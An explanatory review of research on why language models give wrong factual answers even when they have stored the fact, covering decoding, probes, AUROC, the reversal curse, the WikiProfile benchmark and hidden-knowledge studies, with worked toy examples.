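# When language models know a fact but give a competing answer

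## How a language model recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. In doing so it learns many facts, such as who wrote a book or which city is a country's capital, but it also gets many factual questions wrong. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that researchers usually attribute such errors to missing knowledge. But a model may also have learned the right answer and still give a wrong one, because something in the question is more strongly associated with the wrong one. This wrong answer is called the rival answer, and the proposed cause, a stronger competing association, is called interference.

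In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses", the most exact answer, got a probability near zero. The mix-up probably arises because BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The engine is very likely better known than the bus, though Gekhman and colleagues did not measure how often each appears in text.

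The model may have lacked the fact that Volvo makes this bus, or it may have held the fact but answered BMW because "B58" was more strongly linked to BMW. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that missing facts call for larger models or broader training data, while facts that a model holds but cannot reach call for changes after the first stage of training. The difference also matters to anyone trying to judge what a model knows from its answers alone.

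### From a question to an answer

A language model builds its answers from tokens. In English a token is often a full word, but an unusual name may be split into several. The model uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule selects one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates how this process answers questions with the example of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin".

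In closed-book question answering, a model gets only the question, without documents or a search engine. Unless the model guesses or reasons its way to a correct answer, that answer must come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Many models exist in two versions. A base model has gone through only pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on questions with answers and on other instructions, hundreds of thousands of them by Jurafsky and Martin's account. The difference affects what counts as an error, because an instruction-tuned model tends to answer at once, whereas a base model may carry on writing. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats "New York" as a wrong factual answer when a model uses it to continue "The capital of USA is", but treats a general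 phrase in the same place as no attempt at the fact.

The probabilities start out as raw scores. For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a logit, a number that can be positive or negative and has no fixed limit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

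Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

This example uses the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and an imaginary vocabulary of only four tokens, each a city. The right answer is Canberra, but Sydney is larger and more famous. The logits below are invented, and the two models differ only in their logit for Canberra.

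| Token | Logit, model A | $e^z$ | Probability | Logit, model B | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3.0 | 20.09 | 61.4% | 3.0 | 20.09 | 88.3% |
| Canberra | 2.3 | 9.97 | 30.5% | −8.4 | 0.0002 | 0.001% |
| Melbourne | 0.5 | 1.65 | 5.0% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 7.3% |
| Perth | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3.1% | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4.4% |

In model A, the four exponentials add up to 32.71, so Sydney's probability is 20.09 / 32.71, or 61.4%, and Canberra's is 9.97 / 32.71, or 30.5%. In model B, Canberra's exponential is so small that nearly all the probability is split among the other three cities.

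*Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, as always taking the most probable token. Under this rule both models answer "Sydney" every time. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the models apart, although model A gave the right answer a probability of almost one in three and model B gave it one in a hundred thousand. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real models, that greedy decoding depends on the largest single-token probability and hides all the smaller ones. An accuracy score based on greedy answers also misses this difference between the models.

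Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so it can produce some answers that greedy decoding misses. In ten draws, model A would produce "Canberra" at least once about 97% of the time. Model B would have only about a 1% chance of producing it even in 1,000 draws. Researchers often divide every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 makes the leading token more likely and lowers the probability of "Canberra" in model A from 30.5% to 19.6%, so a count of sampled answers means little unless the temperature is also reported.

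Most real answers are several tokens long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The 0.761 for BMW is such a product. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable whole answer. Suppose a model gives 40% to "San" and 35% to "Boston" as the first token, and after "San" it splits its probability evenly between "Francisco" and "Diego". Boston is then the most probable answer at 35%, compared with 20% each for San Francisco and San Diego, but greedy decoding picks "San" first and never outputs Boston. The first answer token matters a lot because later tokens can only continue the answer it starts.

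### Looking inside the model

A modern language model computes its output probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token, every layer takes in a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, updates it and passes it on. The model converts only the hidden state that leaves the last layer into logits.

The logit lens applies this final conversion early. A researcher takes the hidden state from a middle layer, converts it as if it came from the last layer, and reads off the most probable tokens. The course notes in Northeastern's *Week 1* describe the middle layers as holding evolving predictions, which the lens tries to show. For the Australian question, it might show Canberra as the most probable answer in a middle layer and Sydney in a later one. The reading is approximate because a middle layer may not hold its information in the same format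 as the last layer. In some models, the lens gives no sensible results until the late layers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect some property, here whether an answer is correct. They run many questions paired with correct or incorrect answers through the model, record the hidden state for each pair, and fit the classifier to distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A probe can detect information that never affects which token the model outputs. The probe also learns from the labelled examples, so there is always some doubt about how much of its success is due to the model and how much to its own training.

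Researchers commonly judge a probe, or any other score meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

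AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that the scores are reliable as probabilities. If the correct and wrong answers in each pair come from different questions, a scoring method can also get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones, without identifying the right answer to any of them.

### Three claims in one phrase

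People often explain errors like the BMW answer by saying that the model knows the right answer but retrieves a competing one. This explanation combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that the model has stored the fact, that the fact was available for this particular question, and that a competing association caused the error.

A single wrong answer does not show whether a model has stored a fact. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot name Oasis as the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have learned this, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it from that question, and would answer correctly if asked where Oasis first played. Showing that the fact is stored requires an easier test than the failed question, such as giving the model the original passage with its last words missing, and researchers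 disagree about which tests show knowledge. An easier test can also give the answer away. Sok and colleagues point out that a person who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it.

Whether a fact is available to a model depends on the wording of the question and its setting. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) take questions that a model repeatedly answers correctly, change the setting slightly, and collect the cases where the model then answers wrongly. Evidence about whether a fact was available when a model failed must therefore come from the same wording and setting. Both the next-token distribution and repeated samples provide this evidence. By that measure, Canberra was available to model A but, for practical purposes, not to model B.

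A model can give the right answer a fair probability without having stored the fact. For example, a model that has learned only that capitals tend to be large cities might spread its probability over a handful of Australian cities and give Canberra a decent share. The 1.2% that Gemma gave to "Volvo" is also weak evidence of stored knowledge, since Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the name may have come up simply because it appears in the question.

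The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Interference means that the model would have given the correct answer without the competing association. A rival's higher probability doesn't show this, because some rival beats the correct answer in every greedy error, and softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one token gains the others lose. Deleting "Sydney" from the two toy models gives a better test. In model A, Canberra's share rises to 79%, and greedy decoding now gives the right answer. In model B, Melbourne takes over with 62%, and Canberra stays below 0.01%. Sydney kept model A from answering Canberra, but in model B it seems only to have filled in for an answer the model didn't have. The test is still incomplete, because in a real network the association with Sydney might also have lowered Canberra's logit in an earlier layer, and deleting a word at the end would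 not undo that.

A model may give a famous wrong answer whether or not it has learned the right one. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does not know who directed a certain film and names a better-known director instead. The error would look the same if the model had learned the right director but the more famous name displaced it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to weaken or strengthen the competing association without changing the fact itself, and see whether the answer changes.

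## What it means to know a fact and still answer wrongly

A wrong answer counts as a recall failure only if another test shows that the model holds the fact. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test based only on a model's output. These tests give conflicting results in three cases: a lucky guess, a fact that the model states for one phrasing of the question but not another, and a name that it picks out from a list but never produces without one.

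| Test | Lucky guess | Right in one phrasing only | Recognised, never produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Passes | Depends on the phrasing used | Fails |
| Consistent correct answers | Passes if the model makes the same guess every time | Fails if the test includes rewordings | Fails |
| Choice among options | Can pass | Can pass | Passes |
| Completion of the original text | Passes if the text gives enough clues | Passes if the original wording is the one that works | Fails unless the text brings out the name |

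### One correct answer

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, one of the earliest and most widely used tests of factual knowledge in language models. LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a missing word, such as "The capital of Germany is ___", and measures how highly a model ranks the right word among all the words in a fixed list. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) still defined knowledge in a similar way, counting a fact as mastered if the model correctly fills the gap in a sentence that states it.

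A model can pass this test by guessing. *E-BERT* (2019) found that BERT, an early language model from Google, gave people native languages that matched the sound of their names, even when it had no factual basis for the answer. BERT scored well this way because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. But the approach fails for people like Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To filter out such guesses, the researchers asked BERT separately which language the names "Jean" and "Marais" commonly come from. If BERT linked either name to French, they no longer counted its correct answer about the actor Jean Marais as enough evidence that it knew his native language.

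The test can also miss facts that a model holds. A relation can usually be expressed in more than one way, so a model that fails on one sentence might succeed on another. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) therefore treats a LAMA score as a lower bound on what a model knows, and a more varied set of prompts did raise BERT's scores considerably. But according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts.

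### Repeating and rewording the question

Asking the same question several times can reduce the effect of luck, depending on how many correct answers count as a pass. A model that picks at random among four plausible names, one of them correct, has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, but less than a 3% chance of being right in more than half of eight attempts. Sok and colleagues require only one correct answer in 16 attempts for one of their measures, and they say it shows that an answer is reachable, not that the model can choose it.

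Repeating the question does not rule out systematic guesses, because a model that infers a person's language from their surname will probably make the same inference all eight times.

Rewording the question is a different check, but it is unclear how much consistency to require. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) notes that models can complete equivalent sentences inconsistently, and asks whether a model must get every paraphrase right to count as knowing the fact. It also asks about related facts, such as whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. Requiring this related knowledge seems too strict, since many football fans could name a player's club but not where the player lives. In the paper's survey, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions of knowledge.

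### Recognition and recall

Calderon and colleagues define recall as retrieving a stored fact without outside cues, and recognition as identifying it among alternatives. People often recognise a name they could not recall. Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence for this varies considerably in strength.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on 2,146 prompts covering six kinds of fact. For some kinds, such as who wrote a book or founded a company, small models almost never produced the right answer. Yet when the test compared the right answer with only a random wrong one, every model gave the right one the higher probability at least half the time. Chance alone would give half, so the lowest of these scores are not evidence that a model knew the facts. A model could also favor the right answer over a random one just because it was the more common name.

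*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) measured the effects of training a model further on a specialised subject. The share of exactly correct free-form answers on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This pattern is consistent with the model losing recall but not recognition, though it does not show that the model still recognised the particular facts it had stopped producing, because the tests contain different questions.

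Sok and colleagues controlled for this kind of problem more closely. They gave a model the first token of the correct answer and, separately, the first token of a wrong answer of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. For an Olympic host city, these might be "P" for Paris and "L" for London. If a first token only narrows down the possibilities, the model should continue from both with equal confidence. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. Although the effect is modest, it shows that the models had some information about answers they were unlikely to produce, because the correct token was not among their leading candidates on these questions.

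Gekhman and colleagues extend recognition into a general measure of knowledge, which is how often a model scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The score can come from the model's internal states or from its output.

### The reversal curse

Recall can also depend on which half of a fact the question supplies. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Because the people were fictitious, the model could not have learned about them earlier. The training data included 30 rewordings of each fact, all with the two halves in the same order.

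When the name came first in training, the model supplied the description from the name 50% of the time, but never the name from the description. When the description came first, it supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 0.1% of the time. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also found that, given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The pattern was the same with larger datasets and other models. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they had no general difficulty with reversal.

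GPT-4 showed a milder version with real people. Given ten attempts at each question, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that training text rarely puts the parent first, but they could not check this because they had no access to GPT-4's training data.

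Researchers have traced the effect both to how models are trained and to what they are trained on. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) emphasize the data in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Because a few entities account for most mentions in any large body of text, many facts about the rest will appear in only one order, however much text a model is trained on. They greatly improved the model's performance on reversed questions by also training it on reversed text with names kept intact.

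A reversed fact is a hard case for any definition of knowing. GPT-3 could reproduce the invented facts in their original order, so it had stored something, but there was no evidence in its output probabilities that it could use them in reverse.

### WikiProfile: encoding and knowing as separate tests

Calderon and colleagues handle these hard cases with two definitions, a lenient one for whether a model has stored a fact and a strict one for whether it knows the fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

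Two of the ten questions test whether a model encodes the fact. The first gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, for it to continue. The second follows the same passage with a question asking for the bassist's name, because instruction-tuned models may not continue a text in the expected way.

Four more questions test knowledge without providing the passage. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in more casual wording. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these, each with three plausible wrong options.

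A model answers each question eight times, and an automatic grader marks the answers. The grade $g(q)$ for a question $q$ is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out vague or incomplete answers. With $E_f$ for the two encoding questions about a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ for the four knowledge questions, the definitions are:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

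A model encodes a fact if it answers at least one of the two encoding questions correctly more than half the time, and knows it only if it answers each of the four knowledge questions correctly more than half the time. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking (intermediate text that a model writes before its answer) and collected about 4.5 million responses. They checked their grader, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, against one based on GPT-5 on 4,160 responses, and the two agreed on 98.2%.

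The combination of encoding, knowing and thinking gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each for four of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes it but knows it only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
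| Recall failure | Encodes it but does not know it even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows it | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | Does not encode it but knows it with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts despite encoding them (the sum of the second and third rows). Thinking recovered more than half of these, and 40% to 65% across the models trained to think. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

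They also argue that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the recall-failure profile grew from 13% to 32%. But the largest model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall, and it was also much better at recall. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest.

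### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the fifth of Wikipedia pages with the fewest views, with popular facts, from the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Ten of the 13 models had a clearly larger gap in recall than in encoding.

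Out of every 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but could not directly recall about 35 and failed to encode only five or six, so most of its errors on rare facts were recall failures. This doesn't show that popularity affects recall more than encoding, because encoding scores are so close to 100% that they can differ only slightly. Failures to encode a fact were 11 times as common on the little-read pages (5.5% against 0.5%), whereas failures to recall an encoded fact were only 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%).

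Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In the multiple-choice versions, nine models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

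The results support the claim that the models can use these facts to answer a reversed question under favourable conditions. They are weaker evidence that the association runs in both directions, because a multiple-choice question includes the answer. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can go from the band to Bobby Paterson, which is the direction it learned, and match him to the question. It may also be able to rule out some wrong options, such as Friends Again, which the question names as the musicians' former band.

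Wording mattered less than the earlier work on BERT might suggest. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the Wikipedia-like and casual phrasings and found no significant difference, so neither style was harder overall. A model could still get some facts right only in one style and other facts only in the other, yet have the same overall score in both.

### Does completing the passage show that the model has the fact?

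The figure of 95% to 98% depends on the encoding test, and the main objection to that test is that the passage supplies clues. The opening of the Love and Money article gives the city, the year, the style of music and the names of three other members. A model might infer a plausible bassist from these without having stored the fact. Some of the apparent recall failures would then involve facts the model never knew.

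Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to avoid anything easy to guess. One example of what to reject was a sentence that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz, which makes "Iran" an easy guess. Further checks for difficulty and for a single possible answer removed almost two-thirds of the 33,709 candidates. The encoding test did not allow thinking, so a model could not reason its way to the answer in writing. Even when they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, which in practice requires every graded answer to be right, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

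The results with thinking offer some further support for the encoding test. If the test detects stored facts, thinking should help mainly with facts that pass it. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models could not directly recall, but less than 20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues accept that inference could explain part of this difference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

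These checks handle easy guesses and luck well, but they are less good at catching an inference that a model makes without writing it out and repeats every time, as BERT did with surnames. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so not every model can infer the answers from the passages. But larger models are better at drawing such inferences, and the figures of 95% to 98% come from the strongest models. Researchers could measure the problem with similar passages about events after a model's training data ended, where any correct completion would have to be a guess. Without that baseline, 95% to 98% is best read as an upper estimate. It also applies only to facts from Wikipedia, which most developers are likely to include in their training data.

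A separate objection is that the two definitions create a gap by themselves. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that its results on different questions are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. It would seem to have lost access to a third of what it had stored, even though the passage made no difference. In practice, results on the same fact are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller. If the model always got both phrasings of a question right or both wrong, it would pass all four knowledge questions 81% of the time.

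Under the strict definition, which requires a model to pass all four questions, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it encoded. The figure rises to 83% when it has to pass only the two direct questions. So about half of its apparent recall problem comes from the reverse questions, which ask for a different answer from the one in the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues recognise that this could bias the comparison between directions, and they found the same difference when they included facts that the models did not encode. That check supports the reversal result, but the overall total still depends on the definitions.

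The failures on direct questions are better evidence that models encode facts they cannot always recall. For about 17% of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 could give the answer when it had the passage but not reliably when it had only the question. Clues in the passage may explain some of these cases, but probably not all, because Calderon and colleagues had screened the passages to prevent GPT-5 from inferring the answers.

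### Recall failure without a rival

A recall failure does not show that a competing answer interfered. WikiProfile's grades record how often a model is wrong, but not which wrong answers it gives. When asked eight times which band Paterson formed, one model might wrongly answer "Friends Again" every time, while another might name eight different wrong bands. Both would fail the question, but only the first pattern suggests a competing answer.

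A weak link to the right answer can be enough to cause a failure. Sok and colleagues describe a theory that attributes tip-of-the-tongue states in people to a weak connection between a word's meaning and its sound. The reversal curse in GPT-3 looks like an extreme case. The model had learned invented facts in one order, but when it was asked about them in the other order, the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Removing the most likely wrong name would have left the correct one with no advantage over the others.

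## Reading the correct answer from a model's internal states

WikiProfile and the earlier tests of knowledge use only a model's output. Researchers can also train a probe on hidden states and check whether it identifies the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. If it does, the model may hold information that its answers do not show. The strength of this evidence depends on what the probe detects and how much the output probabilities already reveal.

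### Choosing among sampled answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this claim in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. The probe worked best on the hidden state at the answer itself, such as at the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When they asked Mistral 7B Instruct which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked "Blaenavon".

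The table shows the model's accuracy on TriviaQA under three ways of choosing an answer. "Mostly wrong" questions are those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once.

| Questions | Greedy answer | Most common of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly wrong | 11% | 0% | 53% |

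The 53% is less impressive than it looks because, by definition, the right answer is always in the pool for these questions and is never the most common one. Picking one of the 30 samples at random gave 15%, but picking at random from the distinct answers would do better. With only Caerleon and Blaenavon to choose from, it would be right half the time. Orgad and colleagues do not report that baseline. The probe also did worse than choosing the most common answer on questions the model mostly got right, so some of its gain may come from ignoring how often each answer appeared.

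The four-point gain over all questions is better evidence because it includes both the successes and the losses. But the gain did not appear in the base version of Mistral, where the probe scored 62% and the most common answer scored 65%.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Orgad's, turned the idea into a definition. They take all the correct answers to a question, including alternative names, and all the plausible wrong answers of the same type. They then give every candidate a score and count how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. For a question $q$ with correct answers $C$, wrong answers $W$ and a scoring method $S$, the result is:

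$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,c) > S(q,w)\right]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie adds 0. The model's knowledge of a fact, $K$, is the average of $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model knows a fact perfectly if $K$ equals 1.

Knowledge in this sense is relative to a scoring method. An external method can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by more than chance variation would explain.

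One external method scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Another adjusts that probability for the answer's length. A third, called P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct and uses the probability that it replies "correct" as the score.

The question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has two correct answers, George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans, because Eliot was Evans's pen name. The scores below are invented.

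| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | No | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Thomas Hardy | No | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. Answer probability ranks George Eliot above Brontë and Hardy, but ranks Mary Ann Evans below all three wrong candidates, so $K_q$ is 2/6, or 0.33. P(True) ranks every pair correctly except Evans and Austen, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. The probe ranks all six correctly and scores 1. Its relative advantage is 200% over answer probability and 20% over P(True). The definition uses the 20% figure because P(True) is the best external method here.

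All the candidates answer the same question, so a method cannot score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. But $K$ does not measure how far a correct answer outscores a wrong one. For the Volvo B58 question, answer probability ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly, P(True) ranked 5, and the probe ranked all 8. The probe still gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and it scored "Volvo" at 0.080, only slightly above "BMW Group" at 0.065.

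### The Inside-Out experiment

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents an artist and who wrote a book. These relations have many possible answers, which makes guessing difficult, and each question usually has only one correct answer.

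For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. For the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the correct answer, they added it from their dataset. Another language model marked the candidates, and its marks matched human judgement more than 99% of the time.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 2,000 separate questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. The researchers paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They chose questions the model could answer because a probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might learn only whether the model knows the answer, instead of which answer is right.

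The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any external method for all three models on all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external method in every case, and it did especially well on Llama, which is why Llama's gap was small. These models were often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% if the answer's probability must also be below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck. For the B58 question, the 1,000 samples contained only four different wrong answers, so a random ranking would put the correct answer first a fifth of the time. Luck is less likely when the samples contain more distinct wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues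 do not say how many of the 9% it could explain. The average $K$ does not have this problem, since random scoring gives about 0.5 however many candidates there are.

The researchers also used the probe to choose the final answer from the 1,000 samples. This raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the sample with the highest answer probability, which requires no access to hidden states, gave 22.3%, or 1.4 percentage points less than the probe. When the researchers added the correct answer to the pool for every question where it was missing, accuracy reached 32%. This shows that the probe often had no correct sample to choose, though the method isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the answer.

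### How much the output already reveals

A gap between a probe and a model's output may only mean that researchers have read the output badly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a possible conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

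The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures absent from its training data. This looks like a large amount of knowledge that the model's answers don't show.

Villuri and colleagues then calculated the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The margin had an AUROC of 0.89 without any probe. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for valid and invalid conclusions alike, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. For example, if the margin is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model answers YES to both, but a cutoff of 3 would classify both correctly. When the researchers fitted one such cutoff and tested it on new logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect,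 mostly because it centred the margins near zero. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

However, a shifted cutoff cannot explain the gap in Inside-Out, because $K$ depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and adding the same amount to every score does not change that order. The version of P(True) that Gekhman and colleagues used compares just two replies, one for correct and one for incorrect, so it ranks answers exactly as a logit margin would. Their 40% gap therefore remains under the kind of comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend.

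The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues mainly tested whether a model can judge a conclusion from premises in the prompt, while Inside-Out tested whether it can recall a name from its parameters. A YES or NO question has only one cutoff to correct, but a question about an author has a huge number of possible answers. Even on yes-or-no tasks, a probe sometimes found noticeably more information than the output contained. In short maze problems, where the model had to judge whether an ant would end up at a given position, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin reached 0.59.

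The critique does raise doubts about Gekhman and colleagues' prompt for P(True), which asked the models to reply with the letter A or B. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could confuse larger models. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.03. That did not happen in Inside-Out, where P(True) was the best external method, but a better prompt might have improved it further and reduced the gap. To show hidden knowledge, an internal method has to beat every possible external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. They also tested only one type of internal method, so a better probe could make the gap larger.

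### What the probe may be detecting

A probe could also succeed by learning what a good answer looks like. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions, then predicted which were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, gave an AUROC of 0.95 under strict marking, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to spot without using their internal states.

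Short names give fewer such clues, but a probe might still learn to recognise a name that sounds like a real author or record label. Removing the question and probing the answer alone would test this. Villuri and colleagues did something similar when they removed the premises from their logic problems. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.82, so the conclusions themselves accounted for much of its success. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59, much closer to chance.

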